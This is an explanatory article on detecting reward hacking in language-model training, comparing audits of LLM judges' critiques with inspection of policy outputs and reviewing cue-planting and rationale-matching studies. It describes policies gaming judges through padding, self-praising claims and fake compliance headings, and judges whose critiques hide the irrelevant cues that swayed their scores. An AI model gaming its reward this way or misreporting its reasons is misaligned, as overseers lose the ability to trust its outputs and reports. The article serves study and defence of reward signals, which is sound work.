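# Diagnosing reward hacking: reading a judge's critiques versus inspecting the policy's outputs

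## What a judge's critique is, and four ways to audit a reward

Developers usually finish training a large language model with reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, some procedure scores them, and training makes the kind of answer that scored well more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short program can score an answer by checking whether it matches the known solution. Medical advice, essays and explanations of science can't be checked this way, so developers use a second language model to score them. The model in training is the policy, and the model that scores it is the judge. Many judges also write a critique, a short text that explains the score.

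A policy can earn higher scores by doing better work or by exploiting flaws in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. Mean scores alone don't distinguish the two. Ordinary training does nothing to make the reasons in a judge's critique match what determined the score, so the critiques may not show which one happened, even though the judge already writes them and they give reasons in plain language.

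### How a score changes the policy

A common training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy samples a group of answers and the judge scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers that scored above the mean more probable and those that scored below it less probable, while a penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from.

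The division, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) singles out as GRPO's distinguishing step, matters for reward hacking because it can amplify small differences in score. Four answers with scores of 6, 6, 6 and 6.2 produce the same push as four with scores of 6, 6, 6 and 9, because the algorithm rescales both groups to the same spread. So a judge's slight preference for long answers can steer training whenever the answers in a group are otherwise about equally good. The judge's written critique affects the policy only by changing the score.

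### Judges that write and judges that don't

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides reward models into two families. A discriminative (or scalar) model outputs only a number, so there is no critique to read. It is typically a language model whose word-predicting final layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs the score. A generative model writes text, and the training code extracts the score from it. One hybrid design has one output layer for the critique and another for the score.

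Some judges also work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), each criterion has a weight, and the judge, called a verifier, marks it as met or not met. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, so it lies between 0 and 1. A criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight, and an answer earns that criterion's share of the reward by avoiding the fault. Liu and colleagues think explicit criteria make a reward easier to audit, but they warn that a reward from a bad rubric can mislead even when the feedback is fluent.

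The order of writing also matters. A language model generates text from left to right, so a written critique can influence the score only if it comes first. *RepoProbe* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand code repositories, has its judge write a rationale before deciding the score, to reduce rationalization after the fact. A prompt printed in *BoRP* (2026) tells the judge to formulate a rationale and base the score on it, but the required output line begins with the score, so the judge writes the score before any explanation. An auditor therefore has to check the output format more than the instructions.

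Even a critique that comes first may only dress up a preference the judge already had. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, compared three ways of asking five small open-weight models which of two summaries was better:

- a direct verdict with a brief explanation
- a verdict guided by named criteria such as accuracy and conciseness
- notes with quoted evidence, which the judge had to write and could not change before it scored

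When the experimenters padded one summary with redundant text, the locked notes did best and the criteria-guided judges did worst, behind even the direct verdict. This is evidence against the idea that more structured reasoning is automatically more honest, but it is weaker than it looks because the paper's printed criteria-guided template puts the verdict before the explanation.

It is also unsettled whether judges score more accurately when they give the score before or after the explanation. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found better agreement with human annotators when the score came first. Because the study needed only the scores, it could cut each judgment from about 150 tokens to 10. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation and found that most judges got worse on easier items. On hard items, weaker models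 often got much worse, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly. Both results concern the quality of the scores, and a judge that scores well can still misreport the reasons for its scores.

### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

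score = true quality + bias + noise

True quality is what the developers wanted to measure. Bias is anything else in the answer that systematically moves the score, such as length, flattery, self-praise or a favored format. Noise is the part of the score that varies at random. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction between bias and noise, which comes from measurement theory, to language-model judges. Bias, or systematic error, is a problem of validity, and noise, or random error, is a problem of reliability. Averaging over many scores reduces the noise but not the bias, and a judge that returns the same score every time may still be biased.

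Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a state in which the expected bias term grows during training while expected true quality stalls or falls. *RubricArmor* (2026) has a stricter definition, which requires the true objective to decrease as the imperfect reward rises.

Suppose a developer trains a policy to give medical advice. During training, its answers grow from 300 to 600 words, their mean score rises from 6.1 to 8.4 out of 10, and the judge's critiques list thoroughness as a strength.

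Averaged over thousands of answers, noise explains almost none of the 2.3-point gain, so the gain must come from quality, bias, or both. It may be real if the extra 300 words contain warnings and dose limits that the earlier answers lacked, but it is bias if they restate the first 300. If quality rose by 0.5 and bias by 1.8, this would not meet the definition of reward hacking, because quality went up, but most of the gain would still be spurious and a developer would want to know.

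Training logs don't show true quality, so researchers need a stand-in for it. Wang and colleagues plant known biases in controlled training runs. Mahmoud and colleagues compare the training judge's verdicts with those of a reference panel of three stronger judges, which come from different companies and take no part in training. They treat the panel as a better reference, but not as the truth.

### Faithful, plausible, or right

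People who call a critique "good" may mean that it is plausible, that it is faithful, or that it agrees with the reasons a good human reviewer would give. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished the first two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. A faithful critique therefore names the features that caused the score.

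*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) has a working test for something close to agreement. When the judge picks the right answer, a second model checks whether the judge's rationale names a specific, substantive difference between the two answers. Generic praise and appeals to formatting or a confident tone fail. So if a biased judge chose an answer for its formatting, a critique that cites the formatting is faithful but fails the test.

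Each property can hold without the other two:

- **Faithful only.** The critique reads "high score because the answer is long", and length was indeed the cause. No reader finds that a convincing reason, and no good reviewer would give it.
- **Plausible only.** The critique commends a careful use of clinical guidelines in an answer that misquotes them, and the score came from length. It convinces anyone who doesn't check the guidelines.
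- **In agreement only.** The critique notes, in a garbled half-sentence, that the answer omits a dangerous drug interaction. An expert would object to the same omission, but most readers make nothing of the remark, and the low score came from missing headings.

Reading a critique can establish plausibility, and a knowledgeable reader can establish agreement, but reading can't establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to recognize a faithful explanation, they would not need the explanation. They also warn against inferring faithfulness from usefulness. In their thought experiment, a system's explanations are sensible-looking words when the model is right and punctuation marks when it is wrong. These explanations help users make better decisions, although they have nothing to do with how the model decided. Critiques could likewise help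 an auditor tell good answers from bad ones and still misstate the cause of every score.

There is some reason to expect a gap between how plausible a judge's explanation sounds and how faithfully it describes the judge's decision process. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that the way developers train language models favors explanations that sound right over accurate ones. Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed studies in which judges did better when they explained themselves, and found that none had tested whether the explanations were faithful. Better tests have not settled the question, since they all rely on proxies for a decision process that nobody observes directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because the verdict on faithfulness can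 change with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg advised giving up on a yes-or-no answer and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough, on a given kind of input, to be useful.

### Four audits

An auditor who suspects reward hacking can look in four places.

| Audit | What the auditor does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading critiques | Collects the judge's explanations of high scores and follows how they change during training | What reasons does the judge state? |
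| Reading high-reward samples | Reads the outputs that received the highest scores at their stage of training and compares early ones with late ones | What has the policy learned to do? |
| Editing and rescoring | Makes a counterfactual rewrite, a copy with one feature changed and the rest kept as far as possible, and has the judge score both | Does this feature move the score, and by how much? |
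| Probing the judge's internals | Examines the judge's internal activity, for example with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity into many features, few of them active at once, which people can try to name | What does the judge compute on the way to the score? |

In the medical example, reading the critiques turns up the word "thorough", and reading the high-scoring answers shows what fills the extra 300 words. To test the judge with an edit, the auditor pads an early 300-word answer to 600 words without adding information. If the score jumps, the judge rewards length. Probing might find a feature inside the judge that tracks length and affects the score, but it requires access to the judge's weights, which a developer who rents a judge from another company does not have.

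Before editing answers to test a feature, the auditor has to suspect that feature, usually from reading the critiques or the samples. A feature that changes the score isn't necessarily a flaw. The longer answers may be better for patients, and a clinician or a reference panel has to judge the medical content to find out.

### Four ways a critique can fail

A critique can mislead an auditor in at least four ways, and in several of them at once. These categories are analytical and don't reflect how often each failure occurs.

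A critique can omit the cause of the score. The medical judge rewards length, but its critique discusses accuracy and tone. Everything in the critique may be true, and rereading it won't reveal the omission, so researchers plant cues and count how often judges fail to mention them.

A critique can describe the cause of a score as a virtue, calling a long answer "comprehensive". Tapwal and colleagues built their padding test to see whether judges reward length and then call it "detail", and a companion test to see whether they reward an assertive tone and call it "precision". Renaming the cause is easier to audit than omitting it, because it leaves something to follow up. If "comprehensive" appears in more critiques as the answers get longer, that is a reason to measure length. It isn't proof that the judge is rewarding length, because the answers may in fact have become more comprehensive.

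A critique can repeat the policy's own claims. Suppose the policy starts ending its medical answers with the sentence "This advice follows current clinical guidelines", and the critiques start to credit the answers for following current guidelines, although the judge has checked nothing. Such self-praise is one of the biases that Wang and colleagues planted. An auditor who reads only the critiques sees a specific and relevant reason for the score, and would have to read the answer as well to see where the wording came from.

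Finally, the judge can apply a flawed rubric correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues separate this case from errors by the judge, and in their experiments a stronger judge did not fix the problem. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that in these experiments the rubric-based judge preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. The rubric gave 90.2% of its weight to the presence of content, such as a statement that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. A policy can earn that weight by including more statements, and a stock disclaimer satisfies a rubric item about seeing a doctor. The evidence that these criteria caused the loss of quality is only correlational. A critique from such a judge can be faithful, plausible, and accurate about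 every criterion it mentions, so an auditor will find nothing wrong with it unless they also question the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues exposed the problem by asking judges that had never seen the rubric which answer was better overall.

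## Experiments that plant a cue and check whether the judge mentions it

To catch critiques that omit the cause of a score, researchers add a cue to the judge's prompt that has nothing to do with the quality of the answers. They measure whether the cue changes the verdict, then check whether the critique mentions it.

### How the design works

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran a simple version:

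1. Take two answers to the same question and leave their text alone for the whole experiment.
2. Attach an invented label to each, such as a sentence saying that one answer dates from 2025 and the other from 1950.
3. Ask the judge which answer is better and why.
4. Swap the labels and ask again.
5. Compare the two verdicts, and check whether either critique gives the label as a reason.

They did this with 100 pairs of factual answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when that answer had the 2025 label, and in 42% when it had the 1950 label. The difference, 30 percentage points, is the verdict shift rate. In this workshop paper, the cue acknowledgement rate, which is the share of critiques that mention the label, was zero for both judges and every label. The critiques were about clarity, fluency and completeness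 instead.

The swap is needed because a judge may also favor whichever answer comes first, or one answer may be better. On pairs of short stories, GPT-4o chose the first story 77% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and 61% of the time when it was labeled 1950. Position and quality stay the same across the swap, so subtracting one rate from the other removes their effect and leaves the 16 points that the label contributed.

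The shift rate is a net figure. If 35 of 100 pairs moved toward the newer label and 5 moved away from it, the swap would have changed 40 verdicts, but the rate would be 30 points. The rate is therefore the minimum share of verdicts that changed.

### Six judges and six kinds of label

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the design to six judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3 70B. They used 100 pairs of factual answers from ELI5 and 100 pairs of creative writing from the LitBench benchmark. The labels described the text's supposed source (a human, an expert, a language model or unknown), its date, and the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. Each judge gave its choice before a short reason, so the reason could not have influenced the choice.

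When text carried date labels, the judges favored the text labeled as newer and mostly did not mention the date. The largest shift was in Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on creative writing, which moved by 71 points, and none of its critiques mentioned the date. On factual answers, GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 30 points and Llama 3's by 37, and none of their critiques mentioned the date either.

Gemma 3 and Qwen3 were exceptions on factual answers, where 46% and 57% of their critiques acknowledged the date. Their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points, about as much as those of the judges that didn't mention it. So a judge can mention an irrelevant cue and still be influenced by it. An auditor is still better off with such a judge, because its critiques would at least have pointed to the problem.

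On creative writing, even these two judges nearly stopped mentioning the date. Gemma 3's acknowledgement rate fell from 46% to zero and Qwen3's from 57% to 5%, while their shifts barely changed, at 31 and 29 points. The same happened with labels that called one author educated and the other uneducated:

| Judge | Factual answers: shift (points) | Factual answers: critiques that mention the label | Creative writing: shift (points) | Creative writing: critiques that mention the label |
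|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 2.5% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14 | 3.5% | 19 | 3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 32 | 3% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36 | 58% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51 | 76% | 74 | 13% |
| Llama 3 70B | 36 | 7% | 46 | 5.5% |

Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on unstated shortcuts when the criteria are open-ended. The education results mostly fit this, but the date results don't, because the date cue shifted GPT-4o, Gemini, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 less on stories than on factual answers. Even with the smaller shift, their critiques of stories didn't acknowledge the cue more often.

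Another possible explanation is that judges mention a label when it would pass for a good reason. A reviewer might sensibly prefer a newer scientific explanation because it reflects current knowledge. Few people would praise a story for being written in 2025, and the judge can find plenty of other things in a story to praise. The study did not test this explanation, but an older result is consistent with it. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that judges openly favored answers with citations, even fake ones, but did not disclose in their critiques a bias related to knowing that an answer had been refined. If this explanation is right, judges are most likely to disclose the biases that look respectable, and an auditor may well mistake those for sound judgment.

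The ethnicity labels produced the opposite mismatch. On factual answers, 25% of Gemma 3's critiques and 46% of Qwen3's mentioned whether the author was Black or white, yet the labels moved the verdicts by only 0 and 3 points, respectively. An auditor who treated every mention as evidence of bias would have overestimated the labels' effect on the verdicts. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues more generally that a model may repeat a hint from its prompt while reasoning independently of it, or mention the hint in order to reject it.

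Gender labels moved verdicts by at most 6 points, in no consistent direction, and no critique mentioned them. That gives a rough idea of how much results can vary by chance with only 100 pairs. GPT-4o's 6-point preference for "human" over "language model" on factual answers is within that range. Its 18-point preference for "expert" over "unknown" is harder to attribute to chance, and it never mentioned that label either.

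### The rate among verdicts that flipped

An auditor wants to know how often the critique mentions the label when the label decided the verdict. The published acknowledgement rates don't measure this, because they average over all verdicts, including the many that the label did not affect.

In the test of Qwen3 with date labels on factual answers, the judge saw 100 pairs twice and wrote 200 critiques. Of these, 114 (57%) mentioned the date and 86 did not. A shift of 32 points means that the judge's verdict changed on at least 32 pairs, which account for 64 critiques. Because 64 is smaller than both 114 and 86, the published figures are consistent with the judge mentioning the date in all of those 64 critiques or in none of them.

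The problem disappears when the rate of mentions is close to zero. Claude 3 Haiku's 71-point shift implies that at least 142 critiques came from pairs in which the label changed the verdict, and none of them mentioned it. With education labels on creative writing, Qwen3 mentioned the label in 26 of 200 critiques, while at least 148 came from pairs in which the label changed the verdict. Even if all 26 mentions were in those critiques, the judge disclosed the label in at most 18% of them. The study therefore provides solid evidence that judges leave out the label where it found near-zero rates and large shifts, but higher rates such as 57% are much less informative about how often judges disclose a label that changed their verdict than they appear.

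### When the explanation changes and the verdict doesn't

The label can also change how the judge describes the answers, which counting mentions doesn't detect. Tapwal and colleagues had five small judges compare pairs of summaries, and measured changes in the verdict and the explanation separately. In most of their experiments, both summaries were paraphrases from the same language model, so neither should have won. Two people checked 100 of the pairs; one rated 94 as ties and the other rated 92.

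The judges saw the summaries under five conditions:

- **Blind:** no labels.
- **Truth:** labels that assign one summary to a language model and the other to an older, extractive method. (With two paraphrases from one model, "truth" is only the name of the condition.)
- **Flip:** the same labels the other way round.
- **Placebo:** a credible-looking badge that carries no information.
- **Reveal-after:** flipped labels first, then the true ones, with a chance to revise.

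The main measure for verdicts was how many judgments moved toward the side the label favors, compared with the blind condition. For explanations, the researchers looked only at pairs whose verdict stayed the same. They converted each critique into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between the critiques written with and without labels. They also checked whether the wording had moved closer to a description of the favored label.

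Labels had a large effect on verdicts, though perhaps not the one the paper's framing implies. When the prompt asked for a direct verdict and showed no labels, the judges split fairly evenly between the two summaries. With true labels, three of the five judges chose the first candidate in all 1,000 comparisons. When the labels were flipped, two of those three again chose the first candidate every time and the third did so 800 times, whereas following the labels would have reversed the result. The presence of labels changed the verdicts, but a preference for one label over the other can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also put different labels on two copies of the same text, and the judges called a tie in at least 976 of 1,000 cases, which is weaker evidence of label-following than the headline result.

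The explanations also changed while the verdicts stayed the same. About 43% of Mistral-7B's critiques and 25–35% of Llama-3.1-8B's had wording aligned with the label, compared with 10% or less for the other three judges. The paper also reports an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between the paired critiques, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the paper's formula, the embeddings would have to point in largely opposite directions, which would be strange for two comments on the same summaries. The reported size of this effect may therefore be unreliable.

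### Padding, an assertive tone and locked evidence

Labels sit outside the answer, in a part of the prompt that a policy normally can't write. A policy that exploits its judge does so through length, tone, format or what it says about itself, so an auditor can learn only a limited amount from the label experiments. A judge that doesn't mention a 1950 label might still mention length, because length is a feature of the answer that a critique can discuss.

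Tapwal and colleagues ran tests with padding and an assertive tone, neither of which changes a summary's facts. These tests come closer to reward hacking. The table gives the range across the five judges for each of the three ways of asking. A critique "echoes" the cue if its wording aligns with that cue, for instance by praising the padded summary's detail.

| How the judge works | Verdicts moved by padding | Critiques that echo the padding | Verdicts moved by assertive tone | Critiques that echo the tone |
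|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 4–11% | 30–55% | 4–11% | 48–67% |
| Named criteria | 9–14% | 48–70% | 8–14% | 50–70% |
| Locked notes | 0–2% | 15–26% | 0–2% | 18–26% |

The critiques often reflected the cue, and did so far more often than the cue shifted the verdict. An individual critique is therefore a poor guide to whether the cue affected the verdict, since most of the judges that praised "detail" in a padded summary may well have reached the same verdict without the padding. Critiques are more useful in aggregate, because the way of asking that led them to reflect the cue most often also produced the largest shifts in verdicts. This evidence is tentative because it covers only three ways of asking, relies on an automatic scorer to decide whether a critique reflects the cue, and has no confidence intervals.

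Under the locked-notes protocol, the judge's notes cover accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The judge scores each from 0 to 5 using only the notes, then adds up the scores and writes a justification that refers to the notes. In the reveal-after condition, judges with locked notes revised their verdicts in 5–22% of cases, compared with 76–85% for judges asked for a direct verdict.

Part of this stability comes from how often the locked-notes judges called ties. Even without labels, they did so on 82–94% of pairs, which left few verdicts for a cue to change. Ties were the right answer for these near-identical summaries. But a reward has to separate better answers from worse ones, and the experiment doesn't show how well the protocol holds up when one answer is better.

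### Newer judges and long reasoning traces

*The Judge Who Never Admits* tested six judges from 2024 and 2025 and asked each to give one short reason for its verdict. Newer judges still respond to irrelevant cues. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), fake citations changed about 30% of every generative judge's verdicts, including those of Claude Opus with its reasoning mode on.

Reasoning models write a long trace before they answer. Results on whether this makes their verdicts more robust are mixed:

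- *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that robustness to planted biases rose from 83–91% to 91–94% with reasoning on, leaving aside the bias toward long answers.
- Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, told judges that most people preferred the wrong answer. On one set of human preferences, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 73% to 37%. Its non-reasoning relative DeepSeek-V3 did worse still, falling from 70% to 25%, but GPT-4o, which doesn't write a trace either, only fell from 76% to 65%.

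Whether reasoning judges admit more is a separate question, and for an auditor it matters which text one reads. The best figures come from question answering and not from judging. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints and looked at the 10,506 cases in which the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Hint-related words appeared in:

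- the trace but not the final answer in 55.4% of cases
- both in 32.4%
- neither in 11.8%
- the final answer alone in 0.5%

An auditor who read only the final text would have missed more than half of these cases, even though the trace mentioned the hint. The gap varied a lot between models. In 819 cases, GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned the hint in its final answer, while 93% of its traces did. The gap also depended on the hint. When a professor's opinion swayed the models, both the trace and the final answer mentioned it in 58.8% of cases.

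Young counts only answers that match the hint, which comes closer to the rate an auditor wants than an average over all verdicts. The count still includes cases in which the model would have made the same mistake without the hint. The search also counted ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation" as mentions, which probably inflates the figures for traces, because traces run to thousands of words. Earlier work with a stricter standard found lower rates. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), a Gemini reasoning model articulated the influence of a professor's opinion at a rate of 68.2%, while DeepSeek-R1's rate was only 25.2% for a formatting pattern that pointed to an answer.

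There is less evidence about judges themselves, and two studies from 2026 disagree. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, added one sentence to the judge's prompt about what its scores would mean for the model under evaluation, such as retraining, shutdown or deployment. One of their three judges, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, wrote a visible trace. It flagged 33.1% of borderline-harmful answers as unsafe without the extra sentence, and 23.3% when the sentence said that high scores would lead to the model being deployed to millions of users. A keyword search of 4,560 traces found no acknowledgement of the consequences.

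The zero is striking, but it comes from one fairly small reasoning judge. That judge also ran with some randomness, on 150 answers of this kind, so part of the ten-point drop may be chance. The two judges that ran without randomness shifted in the same direction with the same sentence, by 4 and 7 points.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, found that judges were much more open about the cue's influence, though they tested newer judges and a different kind of cue. Their judges, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, could run code and query databases to check whether another AI system had completed a task. A false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts. In one case the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had migrated correctly but still failed the work, and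 its critique made the cause clear by stating "I defer to the expert's judgment."

Other flips in the same study were harder to interpret. One judge confirmed that all 21 files were in their new folders, then marked a requirement as unmet because some placements were "debatable". Another lowered its score because it thought two text-editing macros weren't meaningful enough, though the task had never required them to be meaningful. Brown and colleagues sorted the flips by mechanism and found that in 67% of Sonnet's and 75% of Opus's, the judge had reached the right conclusion before overriding it. The study establishes that capable judges sometimes admit a bias, but it did not count how often the judge named the note as its reason.

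The two studies may differ because they used different models. The difference also fits the earlier suspicion about respectable reasons, since a judge can cite an expert's opinion but not the fate of the model under evaluation. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to run both cues on the same reasoning judge and report how often it mentions the cue when its verdict flips, which nobody has done yet.

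Asking for evidence did little to protect these stronger judges. Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet a checklist that made it give a specific observation for every requirement before passing the work. The share of correct verdicts that the false note overturned fell only from 18% to 16%. A one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews lowered the share to 5%, although its wording anticipated this cue. The checklist limited when the judge could pass work but, unlike locked notes, left it free to fail work that its own evidence supported, and this difference may matter.

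## Benchmarks that compare the judge's reasons with reference reasons

A critique can show whether the judge noticed what makes one answer better than another, even if it never mentions an irrelevant label. The usual benchmarks for judges measure only how often the judge picks the answer known to be better from a pair. In 2026, several teams began also comparing the judge's reasons with reference reasons. They found that judges with nearly the same accuracy gave reasons of very different quality, which is the best argument for reading critiques.

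### Right verdict, wrong reason

A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with mathematics, where a flawed derivation rarely arrives at the correct number. In the paper's tests, models that solved a math problem almost always had valid reasoning. But when Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly picked the better of two answers, its critique was flawed in 33.6% of cases, compared with 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44.2% for a small model trained specifically as a judge.

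Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, call this spurious correctness. In their example, a user writes that they froze during a presentation. One answer offers comfort and some advice in a bulleted list, while the other explains the role of the amygdala and tells the user to practice more. The judge correctly prefers the first answer but gives its bullet points as the reason, whereas the reference reason is that the first answer is kind and the second is not.

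The rate counts only pairs on which the judge was right:

spurious correctness = right verdicts whose reasons don't match the reference ÷ all right verdicts

If a judge picks the better answer in 74.1% of pairs and 40% of those correct verdicts are spurious, it is right for a reason that matches the reference in 44.5% of all pairs. Lai and colleagues call this percentage the judge's fidelity score.

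They measured this on three existing benchmarks, HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference:

1. Gemini 3 Pro writes a reference reason for each pair. For HelpSteer3 it merges the comments of several human reviewers. For the other two benchmarks it sees only which answer won, and explains why.
2. The judge under test writes a critique and picks an answer.
3. Gemini 3 Pro extracts the decisive factors from the reference and checks whether the critique names them. A vague remark, such as that one answer is more detailed, fails the check.

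### Two judges with nearly the same accuracy

Lai and colleagues compared RRM-32B, a specialized judge, with Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model less than half its size. The two models' accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each benchmark. But on HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts were spurious, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's.

The researchers then used each judge to train a policy, starting from Qwen3-8B both times. The judge compared each of the policy's answers with another model's answer to the same prompt, and the policy received a reward of +1 if the judge preferred its answer and −1 otherwise. An answer that was much longer than the comparison answer automatically received −1, which limited how much the policy could increase its reward by padding.

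The reward rose steadily in both runs. On outside tests of science, coding, instruction following and general ability, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. A developer could not have predicted this from the judges' accuracy scores, but the judges' reasons already differed before policy training began.

Lai and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B as a judge in two ways. In one run it earned a reward whenever its verdict was right, and in the other only when its verdict was right and its reasons matched the reference. The last column of the table gives the average test score of the policy trained with each judge. Before training, the policy scored 53.9.

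| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 | On RewardBench 2 | On PPE-Preference | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% | collapsed |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts alone | 75.5% | 46.9% | 29.0% | 45.7% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 14.6% | 26.9% | 61.7 |

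Training on verdicts alone made the judge slightly more accurate but its reasons worse. This effect may depend on the model, because the same training barely changed the smaller Qwen3-8B, whose rate on HelpSteer3 fell from 45.8% to 44.6%.

RRM-32B's bad reasons may have caused the collapse, but the two judges also differ in size and training, and any of these differences could be responsible. One result in the table also counts against bad reasons as the cause. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone raised its spurious correctness on all three benchmarks, yet the policy trained with this judge did marginally better than the one trained with the original.

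Lai and colleagues also report correlations across all seven judges they used to train policies. The fidelity score correlates with the policy's average score at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, while accuracy correlates at only 0.22 to 0.38. Much of this gap comes from one judge, RRM-32B, which had high accuracy but whose policy collapsed. Without it, the paper's figures give correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.8 for accuracy. Fidelity still has the higher correlation on every benchmark, but six judges built from two starting models are too few to support a strong conclusion from the difference.

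The comparison between the two ways of training a judge is better evidence, since both used the same starting model, data and settings. Adding the reward for reasons improved the resulting policy's average score by 2.3 points with the 14B judge and by 2.1 points with the 8B judge. So supervising a judge's reasons seems to produce a better reward. This doesn't show that an auditor can predict a collapse by reading an existing judge's reasons. The evidence for that claim comes mostly from RRM-32B.

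### Matching reasons one at a time

Lai and colleagues' test gives each critique a pass or a fail. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen team, instead counts how many of the human reviewers' reasons the judge found. The team calls the result "rationale consistency" and uses a procedure called MetaJudge to measure it.

They took 1,000 pairs from HelpSteer3 and had GPT-5 split the reviewers' comments into atomic reasons, each of which makes a single specific point. Vague praise and duplicates dropped out, which left three to seven reasons per pair. The judge under test lists its own reasons, most important first, up to a fixed number such as five. Another model then scores how well the judge's reasons match the human ones, from 0 for a missing or vague point to 1 for a full match. Each of the judge's reasons can count toward only one human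 reason, so a single broad remark can't earn credit for several. For each pair,

rationale consistency = total match score ÷ number of human reasons

and the judge's overall figure is the average over all pairs.

Across 19 models, rationale consistency distinguished judges with similar accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap. The ranking doesn't seem to depend on the particular setup. Two different matching models gave almost identical scores, and the order of the judges stayed much the same on 207 creative-writing pairs with different human annotators.

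Even the best models scored only about 0.4. Wang, Liu and colleagues interpret this as a large gap between model and human judgment, but the number is hard to interpret without knowing how closely two human reviewers would match, since reviewers can prefer the same answer for different good reasons. The human lists also contain only faults, so a judge gets no credit for a sound remark about a strength unless it corresponds to a listed fault. The differences between judges' scores are therefore more informative than how far the scores fall below 1.

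### Exploits that critiques bring to light

Individual critiques are often more useful than the averages for finding reward hacking. In one of the Qwen team's examples, a user asks for advertisements for a product called Tips, saying that playing your game in advance relieves stress, and sets a limit of 100. The first answer gives four slogans with hashtags, but it never names the product, and most of the slogans exceed 100 characters. The second answer has a heading for ads of under 100 characters, followed by three short slogans that name the product and stay within the limit but leave out the idea of playing in advance.

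Human experts preferred the second answer, as did o3 and o3-mini. o3's critique matched three of the four human reasons, while o3-mini's matched none. o3's critique noted that the first answer broke the limit and omitted the name, and that the second left out "in advance". o3-mini's critique credited the second answer for presenting its ads as "Under 100 Characters" and faulted the first for not mentioning the character count. It also praised the emoji and the labels on each option.

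o3-mini gets full marks for this pair on an accuracy benchmark, but its critique points to a weakness that a policy could exploit. If the judge gives credit for the claim to respect a limit, the policy can add the claim and ignore the limit. This is the self-praise problem from the medical example, and the auditor can spot it by reading the critique alongside the answer, without any reference reasons. The example doesn't prove that the heading decided the verdict, because the second answer did keep to the limit. The auditor can test this by putting the same heading above slogans that are too long and having the judge score them again.

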